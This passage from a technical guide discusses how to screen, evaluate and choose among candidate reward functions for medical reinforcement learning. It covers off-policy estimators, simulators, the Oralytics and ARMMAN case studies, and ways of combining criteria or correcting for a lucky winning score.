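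Penalizing departures from the clinicians' recorded doses gives only partial protection, because a large enough error in the reward can outweigh the penalty.

Experiments also show that fitting people's comparisons is not enough to ensure a good policy. Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In the landing task, policies trained on these rewards landed on target 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the simulator's own reward. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the rewards were learned from about 5,700 comparisons per rater. Policies trained on them averaged a return of 1,011 under the simulator's reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained directly on that reward. Some of the difference may be because the raters' preferences differed from the simulator's reward.

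Comparisons can also leave important weights uncertain. In a car-racing simulator, the same researchers used 1,429 lap-time comparisons to learn how much to reward progress along the track. The smooth coefficient gave a weight of 7.0, and a standard method gave 0.5. The policy trained with a weight of 7.0 had an average lap time of 271 seconds, compared with 278 seconds for the other policy, which also failed to complete a lap with about ten more of the 552 cars.

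Imagined trajectories can cover situations missing from the records. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes EARS, a method that learns rewards from preferences over such trajectories. Its rewards had higher alignment coefficients than those from other methods that avoid running trials. A hospital team could describe a stay in which a severely ill patient gets dose 1 throughout and ask clinicians to compare it with a recorded stay. Their comparisons would expose a candidate that favours undertreatment, as long as they are right about what would happen to the patient.

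The team can check its screen by adding a few deliberately bad rewards to the pool. One could give a point for every hour, another could give minus the dose, and a third could give a random number between 0 and 1 each hour, which in effect rewards long stays. If any of these scores as high as the real candidates, the screen needs fixing before the team acts on its results.

The team can then set aside candidates whose returns are clearly negatively correlated with the yardstick among patients with similar severity at admission. Clinicians should review each one before the team drops it, in case unrecorded differences between patients explain the negative correlation. The remaining candidates can all go on to training, since a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that a reward will train a better policy than one with a correlation of 0.3.

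## Estimating what a policy trained on each candidate would do

A candidate that passes the screen puts past patient stays in a sensible order, but a policy trained on it may give doses that few of those patients received. The next test is to train a policy on each remaining candidate and estimate from the records how patients would have fared under it. This takes far more computing time than calculating returns, and the estimates are often too uncertain to tell the candidates apart.

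The team trains every policy on the 5,000 training patients and estimates its results on the 3,000 selection patients. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the same arrangement for choosing among policies that differ in their training settings. Here the policies differ in their rewards, and returns under different rewards have no common unit, so every estimate has to use the yardstick. The last 2,000 patients stay untouched, which matters because the team has already used the selection patients to write and screen the candidates.

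A team should change only the reward between candidates and keep everything else the same, including how the program summarises a patient's condition. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy that saw only the cluster. They then repeated the clustering and training four times, starting the clustering from a different random point each time. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, although the records, reward and algorithm had not changed.

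### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have given. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions in the record, of

π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives dose a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the clinicians do. If Y is a patient's score on the yardstick, w is the weight and n is the number of patients, the plain and weighted estimates are

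V(plain) = Σwᵢ Yᵢ / n

V(weighted) = Σwᵢ Yᵢ / Σwᵢ

Suppose clinicians choose between the low and high vasopressor doses with equal probability, and the new policy gives the high dose 90% of the time. Each high dose in a record multiplies the record's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The table shows these weights applied to the yardstick scores of the five invented stays from the screening example, each with two decisions.

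| Stay | Doses given | Weight | Yardstick | Weight × yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, low | 0.04 | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| 2 | High, low | 0.36 | 1.36 | 0.49 |
| 3 | High, high | 3.24 | 1.21 | 3.92 |
| 4 | Low, high | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Low, low | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 4.04 | | 4.57 |

The plain estimate is 4.57/5 = 0.91 and the weighted estimate is 4.57/4.04 = 1.13. Both depend almost entirely on stay 3. If that patient had died and scored 0.29, the weighted estimate would have been 0.39.

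The effective sample size measures this dependence. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information:

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the example it is 4.04² / 10.76, or about 1.5 patients out of five.

The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many sets of records, but any one estimate can fall outside the range of possible scores. If two of the five patients had received the high dose twice and scored 1.43, the plain estimate would have been at least 1.85, even though the highest possible score is 1.5. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the recorded scores, but it has some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's score, whatever policy the team is evaluating. The bias shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, so statisticians call the weighted estimate consistent. Tang and Wiens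 use the weighted form because it can be more stable.

Both forms assume that clinicians sometimes gave each dose the policy would give, and that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. They also depend on a model of the clinicians' choices, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Small errors in that model multiply across decisions, so if it underestimates the probability of each recorded choice by 10%, the weight after ten decisions is too large by a factor of 2.9.

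### How quickly the records run out

Many trained policies are deterministic, meaning they always give the same dose in the same state. A patient then gets a weight of zero if any recorded dose differs from the policy's. If the policy has a 1/2 chance of matching the clinicians on each decision, independently of the others, it matches all ten decisions in a record with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 3,000 patients, about three would have a nonzero weight. With three equally weighted patients, the estimated death rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

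When a policy agrees more closely with the recorded decisions, more records match it in full, but long records still rarely do. A policy that matches 90% of decisions matches 35% of ten-decision records, but only 0.05% of records with 72 hourly decisions, or one or two patients out of 3,000. Grouping the 72 hours into 18 four-hour blocks raises this to about 450 patients, but the team can then no longer evaluate dose changes within a block.

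Agreement is correlated from hour to hour. The treatment of patients who needed no vasopressor may match a cautious policy in every hour, while that of unstable patients matches it in almost none, so the few records left can also be unrepresentative.

A common remedy is to soften the policy so that it gives its preferred dose with probability 1 − ε and shares the remaining ε among the other doses. No recorded patient then has a weight of exactly zero. Tang and Wiens note that this estimates the value of the softened policy, which is usually close to that of the original, and that a typical ε is 0.01. With that ε and 25 possible treatments, however, one mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, if the clinicians were equally likely to choose either treatment. A small ε therefore adds little information, but increasing it moves the evaluated policy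 further from the original.

Rare treatments can also shrink the effective sample size, even when records are short. The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* modelled only two decisions per patient, yet its effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. Clinicians prescribed an anticoagulant alone to 2.5% of patients, so matching that choice once multiplies a typical weight by 40, and matching it twice multiplies it by 1,600.

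The effective sample size also differs between candidates. In the same study, it was 2.5% for a policy trained on a reward corrected for patients' initial condition. A table of estimated values can therefore list an estimate based on hundreds of patients next to one based on six.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the need for records that match a policy from start to finish. It trains a model Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that follows dose a in state s if the policy being evaluated makes every later decision. Starting from a rough guess, the method computes a target for each recorded step,

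target = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next recorded state and the sum runs over the doses a′ that the policy might give there. It fits the model to these targets, recomputes them with the improved model, and repeats until the predictions settle. The policy's value is the average prediction for patients' starting states. If the yardstick only gives a score at the end, r is zero until the last step and γ can be 1.

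Suppose every patient starts below the target of 65 mmHg and needs two decisions, and the policy gives the high dose to patients below target and the low dose to patients on target. In the records, 70% of patients reach the target after a first high dose. Patients on target who then get the low dose average 1.2 on the yardstick, and patients still below target who get the high dose again average 0.8. The policy's value is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08. The estimates for the first and second decisions can come from different patients, which lets the calculation use far more of the records.

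Joining patients in this way works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the state contains only blood pressure, and patients who needed a high dose to reach the target do worse afterwards than patients who were at the target all along, the 1.2 is too high for the high-dose patients. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true values. For doses that clinicians never gave, the method extrapolates, as training does, and its output doesn't show which predictions are extrapolations.

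Studies that report the predictions made during training as the policy's value usually overstate it, because training favours doses whose predictions are too high. Across about 450 training runs, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that these predictions were 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q evaluation. Its checklist advises against relying on the training predictions alone when the two estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

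Tang and Wiens tested how well several estimators rank policies on a simulated sepsis task, where researchers can find a policy's true value by running it. Fitted Q evaluation consistently ranked the policies most accurately. According to the stroke study, its rank correlation with the true values was 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for training predictions. The result is encouraging, but Tang and Wiens varied the training settings, and policies trained on different rewards may stray further from the records.

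Fitted Q evaluation also takes more computation because each policy needs its own model, whereas importance sampling can use one model of the clinicians for all of them. Tang and Wiens propose using a fast estimator to discard weak policies and a more accurate one to rank the rest. A team with one policy for each of eight candidate rewards can run fitted Q evaluation on them all, but training each candidate from five random starting points under ten settings produces 400 policies, which makes initial screening more useful. The screening should not rely on importance sampling if the effective sample size is only a handful of patients, because the selection would then be close to random.

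A precise result from fitted Q evaluation can still be wrong. In the stroke study, adding a penalty for early neurological decline to the standard reward raised the policy's estimated gain over physicians from 0.0069 to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. A model then predicted each patient's disability at three months from information recorded before treatment. Rewarding only the difference between actual and predicted disability cut the gain to 0.0033. Correcting the penalty in the same way gave a gain of 0.0025, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. With disability measured after a year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

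A prediction made before treatment is a fixed number for each patient, so subtracting it should lower every policy's value equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. The shrinking gap suggests that the estimator was counting differences in how ill patients were as effects of treatment. But the study also trained a new policy on each reward and dropped separate terms for death and near-complete recovery from the corrected version, so the correction may not explain the whole change. The study estimates that the correction may also remove up to 27% of a real benefit.

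A team can run a cleaner version of this check by keeping the trained policies fixed, subtracting each patient's predicted yardstick score from the actual one, and estimating the values again. If the ranking of the candidates changes, the original ranking was partly due to errors in modelling severity.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's predictions and use reweighted records to correct them. At each step, working backwards from the end of the record, the estimate is

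V(s) = V̂(s) + ρ [r + γV(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for the policy, and ρ is the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) for that step alone. The bracketed term is how much the recorded result exceeded the prediction.

Suppose a policy always gives the high dose, which clinicians give to one patient in four, and the model predicts a score of 0.9 for patients who receive it. Of four similar patients, one received the high dose and scored 1.1. The other three each contribute the predicted 0.9. The patient who received the high dose contributes 0.9 + 4 × (1.1 − 0.9) = 1.7. The average of the four contributions is 1.1, the observed score.

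If the model's predictions are right, the corrections average out to zero even when the ratios are wrong. If the ratios are right, the corrections cancel the model's errors. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two needs to be right. Both will often be wrong in hospital data, because an unrecorded influence on treatment distorts both, and the estimator then has no such protection. The ratios also still multiply over long records, since each step's correction contains the next one.

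Gottesman and colleagues tested several estimators on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, with up to 20 decisions each. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. For each of 50 random splits, they trained a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the rest. Estimates without weighting varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to 100.

Estimates from a model alone were much steadier but implausibly high. With the discounting used, the clinicians' 21% death rate corresponds to a value of about 30, and a death rate of zero to about 50. The model's estimates ran as high as 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be about half as long.

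The weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians, with a fairly narrow spread. It gave similar median values, with much wider spreads, for a policy that picked treatments at random and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. When the researchers switched to a weighted estimator that used no model, the learned policy's possible advantage disappeared. They suggest that some of the model's overestimation had carried over into the doubly robust estimates.

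### Signs that an estimate is unreliable

The team should report the effective sample size beside every estimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* treats an effective sample size under 10% of the patients as too low for importance sampling. The team should also check how many deaths each estimate is based on. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) divides 19,611 sepsis patients into 15,689 for training, 981 for model selection and 2,941 for evaluation. At that dataset's death rate, the 981 patients used for model selection would include about 94 deaths, and an effective sample size of 10% would leave the equivalent of nine.

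A second check is to count how often clinicians gave the recommended dose to similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment looked worse than minimal treatment, which had almost no records. An average over all patients can hide this lack of records, so the team should count separately for the most severely ill.

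Disagreement between estimators is another bad sign. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares rules for giving intravenous fluid to sepsis patients, with lower values meaning less organ failure. One estimator gave 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Another, which allowed for hidden actions, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. Only the second would give a team a clear reason to prefer always giving fluid. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because all the estimators use the same records and can share the same confounding.

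The team can check an evaluation method on policies whose results it can predict. The estimated value of the clinicians' own policy should match their patients' average yardstick score, and a policy that picks doses at random should score badly. But *Position* (2024), which reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, found that random policies could beat trained ones under some combinations of evaluation method and reward. Rankings also changed with the metric and with how the researchers set up the problem. If a random policy scores near the top, the team has no reason to trust the order of the candidates below it.

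A policy can have an acceptable estimated value and still recommend unacceptable doses. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that fitted Q evaluation cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes altering a patient's measurements in controlled ways and comparing the policy's response with treatment guidelines. For the vasopressor program, a team could lower the recorded blood pressure from 70 to 50 mmHg, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the recommended dose does not fall.

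### Seven rewards for sepsis

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning* (Yu and Huang, 2023) compares policies trained on several rewards, using hourly records from 14,012 intensive-care patients. Three basic rewards scored changes in different pairs of measurements, and four more combined them. An algorithm inferred the weight of each measurement from the clinicians' decisions.

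The first pair was two organ-failure scores, SOFA and its shorter version, quick SOFA. The second was mean arterial pressure and lactate. The third was blood oxygen and clotting time, which were the strongest predictors of death in a separate model.

| Reward based on changes in | Doubly robust value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Organ-failure scores | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Pressure and lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
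| Oxygen and clotting | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores, pressure and lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| Organ-failure scores, oxygen and clotting | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' policy | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The second column is calculated from the first, so the two are not separate evidence. Yu and Huang estimated the value of the clinicians' recorded decisions, grouped the decisions by value, and calculated the share of patients in each group who died. They used the resulting curve to estimate each policy's mortality from its value, so any error in the value also causes an error in the mortality estimate. The curve also shows only a correlation. High-value decisions were probably made mostly for patients who were less ill, so the curve cannot show that a policy with a higher value would prevent deaths.

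Yu and Huang do not say which reward they used to calculate the values in the first column. If they calculated each policy's value with the reward that policy was trained on, the column cannot rank the policies. If they used one of the seven rewards for all the values, the policy trained on that reward has an advantage.

The margins of error, between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points, are suspiciously small. A simple death rate among all 14,012 patients would have a margin of about 0.6 points, even with every patient counted in full. An estimate for a policy that the clinicians did not follow should be much less certain. The paper does not report an effective sample size.

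The results are also odd. Pressure and lactate alone produced the worst policy, and oxygen and clotting alone did slightly worse than the clinicians, yet combining them produced the best policy by a wide margin. The measurements may complement each other, but a team that saw this in its own pool should repeat the training from new random starting points before believing it. Yu and Huang report that the learned policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians. They suggest that the policies use drugs only when necessary, but confounding by severity would produce the same pattern.

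They also propose a new estimator, which had lower variance than the alternatives in their tests. However, their upper bound on its bias is the number of steps in the record times the largest possible reward. The bias could therefore be as large as the whole return, so low variance alone is a poor reason to adopt the estimator.

### Simulators fitted to records

A team can also use the records to build a simulator and run each policy in it. If the number of states is limited, the simplest simulator counts how often each state followed a given state and dose. If 50 recorded hours began in one state with the high dose and 40 of them ended on target, the simulator moves a patient in that state who gets the high dose to the target with probability 0.8. If there are many continuous measurements, a regression model predicts how they change instead.

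The length of each simulated stay can affect the comparison. Tang and Wiens suggest starting with the typical length of recorded stays, but warn that a better policy might discharge patients earlier or keep them alive longer.

ICU-Sepsis is a public benchmark built by applying the counting method to the MIMIC-III intensive-care database. It has 716 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses it to generate artificial records, and describes the exercise as semi-synthetic and not a test of treatment effectiveness.

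Other researchers do use simulated results to compare policies with clinicians. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test on a simulator of sepsis care, in which the reward at each step was the negative of the next SOFA score. The new method's policy averaged −5.33, the clinicians' policy −5.59 and a random policy −8.27. The researchers did not use the simulator in training, so the policy could not learn to exploit the simulator's errors. But the new policy beat the clinicians' policy by about a quarter of a SOFA point, and a modest error in the simulator's predictions for unusual doses could account for that difference.

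A simulator built from the same records as the policy can't expose a mistake that comes from those records. In the earlier example of 200 patients, every severe patient received dose 3, so the counting method has no records of severe patients on dose 1. A model that extrapolated from mild patients on dose 1 would predict 95% survival for severe patients, when the true figure was 40%. The harmful policy that gives everyone dose 1 would then look excellent, and simulating more stays would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

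Estimates made from records also can't reveal causes that nobody recorded. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses an artificial sepsis simulator in which some patients have diabetes, which influences both treatment and prognosis in the generated records. The planning method works only from a mixture of patients with and without diabetes. Because the researchers know about the diabetes, they can then measure how its policies do on the true version of the simulator. A hospital has only the mixture, so it can't run this check. Its simulator also can't show side effects that appear after the records end, or how nurses and doctors would respond to the program's advice.

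Simulators are more useful for testing the evaluation method. The team can generate records of 3,000 artificial patients treated by simulated clinicians, estimate the value of each candidate's policy from those records alone, and compare the estimates with the policies' known values in the simulator. If the estimators rank the policies incorrectly even in the simulator, where the team can rule out hidden causes, they are unlikely to do better with real patients. Repeating the test with 10,000 patients shows whether more data would help.

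### Oralytics

Sometimes the records contain no examples of the treatment. Oralytics is a phone app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush. Before each morning and evening brushing, a reinforcement learning program decides whether to send a message. The program keeps learning during the trial, so its designers had to finalize its reward before enrolling anyone.

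In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a simulated test bed and used it to compare candidate settings for the reward of a program that sends people messages about brushing their teeth. The reward scores brushing quality and subtracts a penalty for burdening the user. Without the penalty, the program could send so many messages that people started to ignore them. The algorithm could not easily account for this delayed effect itself, because it had to be simple enough to run unattended on noisy data.

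For the design, the team had data from an earlier study, ROBAS 2, which followed 32 people for 28 days, with two brushing windows a day (1,792 in total). *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) notes that ROBAS 2 sent no messages. Its records could therefore show how people brush, but not how they respond to a prompt. Any response in a simulator based on these data has to come from experts' judgement or other assumptions.

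Such assumptions can determine which reward scores best. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds to the next brushing. If the annoyance reduces brushing over the following days by a total of 4 seconds, the best penalty is low enough that the policy still sends most messages. If the reduction is 12 seconds, the best penalty is high enough to stop the policy from sending them. A team can use a simulator to find the right penalty under either assumption, but not to learn which assumption is true. The team should therefore run every candidate under several plausible responses and prefer one that does reasonably well under all of them.

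The designers then tested the system on people in a registered trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and afterwards resampled the trial's data to re-examine their design decisions. They planned a second phase, a randomised trial, for spring 2025. An unhelpful message about brushing does little harm, so the designers could risk being wrong about some of their assumptions. An intensive-care team has no comparable chance to correct errors in a simulator.

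### Dividing the training budget

Training every candidate to completion wastes computing time on rewards that are clearly poor. *ORSO* (2024) instead divides training time among the candidates as results come in. It generates a set of candidate rewards and keeps a separate policy for each. At every step it selects one candidate, trains that candidate's policy a little further, and scores the policy on the task's own reward. It then updates the candidate's estimated score, selection count, and confidence interval. Candidates that do well get more training, but those with uncertain estimates still get some in case they improve later.

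Suppose a team has enough compute for 40 blocks of training and has eight candidates. It could give each candidate five blocks, or it could give each two and then split the remaining 24 equally among the four with the highest upper confidence limits, so that those four get eight blocks each. The second approach helps only if early results predict later ones, and a reward whose policy learns slowly could be dropped too soon.

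ORSO scores policies by running them, and each run supplies new evidence. A team with only records has to estimate the score off-policy from the same 3,000 patients every time. Evaluating a policy ten times on those patients repeats the same sampling error, so a confidence interval that narrows with every evaluation would be misleading. The team should calculate the interval by resampling patients, and stop training a candidate only when its upper limit falls below another candidate's lower limit. With an effective sample size of a few dozen, the intervals may always overlap. The team would then do better to train all eight candidates fully, since the extra computing time matters less than the risk of discarding a good reward on weak evidence.

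## Choosing one reward function or keeping several

After training and evaluation, the team has several scores for each candidate, and one candidate is rarely best on all of them. The table shows four invented candidates for the vasopressor program (A and B here are not the Reward A and Reward B of the earlier example). Every score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. "Value" is the estimated yardstick score of the policy trained on the candidate, and "support" is the share of that policy's doses that clinicians often gave to similar patients.

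| Candidate | Value | Support | Value for the sickest patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

D has the highest estimated value, but clinicians seldom gave 90% of its doses, so the estimate is mostly extrapolation.

### Combining the criteria

A weighted sum combines the three scores into one. If value has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, B wins when w is below 0.5, A wins between 0.5 and about 0.62, and D wins above that. Changing w from 0.60 to 0.65 therefore changes the winner, and few clinicians could defend one of those weights over the other. A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. With two criteria and candidates scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no choice of weights selects the third.

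Hard minimums suit criteria where a good score elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. If the team requires at least 0.3 on every criterion, D is eliminated, however high its estimated value. The team should set the minimums before seeing any scores, and it can apply them to the lower end of each confidence interval so that a candidate is less likely to pass by luck.

The team can find the Pareto front without setting weights or minimums. A candidate is on the front unless another candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. C is off the front because B equals it for the sickest patients and beats it on the other two criteria. A, B and D are all on the front, so the team still has to choose among them.

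One way to choose is to build an ideal point from the best score on each criterion and take the candidate nearest to it. Xu and colleagues use this rule for their clinical rewards. With only A, B and C in the pool, the ideal point is (0.7, 0.6, 0.6). A is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 away and B is 0.10 away, so B is chosen. Adding D moves the ideal point to (0.95, 0.6, 0.6). A is now 0.29 away, B 0.35 and D 0.71, so the choice changes from B to A even though D is the farthest from the ideal point.

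This is a serious fault when a language model writes the pool, because one extreme program can change which of two sensible ones ranks higher. The team can avoid it by fixing the ideal point in advance. If the ideal is (1, 1, 1), B beats A whether or not D is present. In this case, the team could also remove D by applying the hard minimums before calculating the ideal point.

### How many candidates reach the front by chance

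A place on the Pareto front is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem, because some candidates land there even when scores are random. Suppose 20 candidates have random scores on two unrelated criteria, with no ties. If we sort them from best to worst on one criterion, the candidate in position k is on the front only if it has the best score on the other criterion among the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number on the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

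With three criteria, the candidate in position k has to be on the two-criterion front of the first k candidates. The expected number is

Σ Hₖ / k, for k from 1 to 20, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

This comes to 7.3, so about seven of the 20 candidates reach the front by chance. With four criteria, about 11 do. The front is smaller when the criteria tend to agree and larger when they conflict. It helps to discard candidates such as C, but choosing among the rest depends on a judgement about priorities.

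### Letting a language model choose

A team could leave that judgement to the language model that wrote the candidates. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, on a problem from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to keep them listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

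The researchers modelled this as a restless multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a planner must divide a limited number of interventions among many people whose states change whether or not they receive one. Each woman is either engaged or not, and the reward function gives points for those who are. Giving extra points for low-income women, for example, sends more calls to them.

The Decision-Language Model starts with a plain-language command, such as a request to favour older mothers. Gemini Pro, a Google language model, writes candidate reward functions, and the system trains and simulates a policy for each. The system then gives Gemini Pro the distribution of engaged women by age, income and other features. Gemini Pro picks the reward that best fits the command and uses it as an example for the next round.

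On 16 commands, the resulting policies averaged 0.93 on a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on a human-written version of the goal scores 1. Without the picking and revising step, the average was 0.87. ARMMAN's existing goal, which gives everyone's engagement equal weight, scored 0.57.

The method had difficulty with ambiguous commands. For a command about "technically challenged" mothers, the human-written reward favoured women who used a husband's or relative's phone. One reward from the full method instead required both a husband's phone and enrolment through particular organisations. Simulated results can't correct this misunderstanding, because the model evaluates them using the same mistaken interpretation.

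### The Social Choice Language Model

Commands that name two groups raise a further problem because the groups compete for a limited number of calls. A reward for "low-income and older" women might count only women who are both, or count women who are either and give double weight to those who are both. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes chose rewards that were off the Pareto front and harmed one of the groups it was supposed to help.

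Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, separates writing from choosing. A language model writes 20 candidates in five rounds of four. A separate component, which they call the adjudicator, scores every candidate on each part of the command and applies a rule that the user has picked. The rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences:

- The utilitarian rule takes the highest sum of scores.
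- The Nash rule takes the highest product.
- The egalitarian rule takes the highest minimum.

The three can disagree. Suppose three candidates raise engagement in two priority groups by the following percentages.

| Candidate | Low-income women | Older women | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 2 | 42 | 80 | 2 |
| Y | 25 | 10 | 35 | 250 | 10 |
| Z | 14 | 13 | 27 | 182 | 13 |

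The utilitarian rule picks X, the Nash rule Y and the egalitarian rule Z. The user has to decide which kind of compromise is fair, but can decide before seeing the candidates and explain the decision afterwards. The user can also give one group more weight than another.

Verma and colleagues tested two ways of scoring candidates. In the simulator version, the system creates a separate reward for each group, then measures how well a candidate's policy does under each one. In the version that needs less computation, a language model reads the candidate and its simulated results and rates it from 1 to 5 for each group.

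The main test used ARMMAN data on age, income and education. In each simulation, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 women each week for 12 weeks. Each of the 12 commands specified two priority groups, and the researchers ran every command on 15 versions of the problem. The table shows the average change in engagement compared with the existing goal.

| Method | Both groups' changes added together | Change for the group that did worse |
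|---|---|---|
| One request to a language model | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulator scores, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Simulator scores, Nash | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulator scores, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Language-model ratings, utilitarian | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language-model ratings, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Language-model ratings, egalitarian | 8.2% | −1.6% |

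With simulator scores, all three rules did much better than the Decision-Language Model. The candidates were written the same way in both cases, so most of the improvement probably came from how candidates were chosen. The quality of the scores mattered more than which rule was used. With language-model ratings instead, the Nash rule did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures.

The egalitarian rule is meant to help the group that does worse, but that group gained no more than under the utilitarian rule, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The table counts only women in the most extreme bracket, such as the lowest income level. When the researchers counted the two most extreme brackets, the egalitarian rule did better for that group (0.3% compared with −1.2%). The benefit of a rule can therefore depend on how the team defines the people it wants to help.

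Extra priorities also worked better as criteria for the adjudicator than as instructions in a prompt. Favouring one group can shift calls between other groups that the command doesn't mention. When Verma and colleagues told the Decision-Language Model to avoid such unintended shifts, its average gain for the priority groups fell from 6.8% to −0.3%, and the shifts hardly changed. When they added the same requirement to the adjudicator's criteria, the shifts fell by about two thirds, from 0.316 to 0.099, and the priority groups gained at least as much as before.

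The researchers also proved that if every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate's true result under the rule is at least α² times the best available. This limits the loss from inaccurate scores to 19% when α is 0.9 and 75% when α is 0.5. The proof assumes positive scores, but the simulator scores measure change from the existing goal and can be negative. This matters most for the Nash rule, because the product of two negative scores is positive, so a candidate that harms both groups could win.

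If the scores stay fixed, adding a candidate never changes how these rules rank two others. But Verma and colleagues rescale some of their criteria, including the one for unintended shifts, so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. An extreme candidate could therefore change the choice between two others, as D did above.

The researchers had few recorded calls from which to estimate how much a call helps, so they generated those effects artificially. The experiment provides good evidence about ways of choosing among reward functions but little evidence about how real mothers would respond. A hospital could also write reward functions in one step and choose among them in another, but it would have to use estimates from records, which are much noisier than simulator scores.

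### How much of a winning score is luck

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The top score will be 1.87σ above the true value on average, or about 0.09 points if σ is 0.05 points on the yardstick.

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56σ for two to 1.42σ for eight and almost 3σ for the 400 policies that repeated training can produce.

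Usually the candidates do differ in quality. If τ is the standard deviation of their true values, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average score in the pool. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If true quality and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. The choice is still worth making, because among 20 candidates the winner's expected advantage is about 71% of what the team would get by identifying the best one for certain.

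Shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the pool averages 1.00 and τ is 0.05. One candidate scores 1.15 with a standard error of 0.15, and another scores 1.10 with a standard error of 0.03. After shrinkage the estimates are 1.015 and 1.074, so the candidate with the lower raw score is the better choice. Without this correction, a team will tend to pick policies that match the treatment of few recorded patients, because the estimates for those policies vary most.

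The team can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores. If the result is zero or negative, the scores give no evidence that the candidates differ. With eight candidates, this estimate is rough.

If the team evaluates every policy on the same patients, an unusually healthy sample raises all the scores together and doesn't affect the choice. The team should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the winner's score and the runner-up's, estimating both scores on each resample of patients. If each score has a standard error of 0.05 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.03. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.07 and could hide a real difference.

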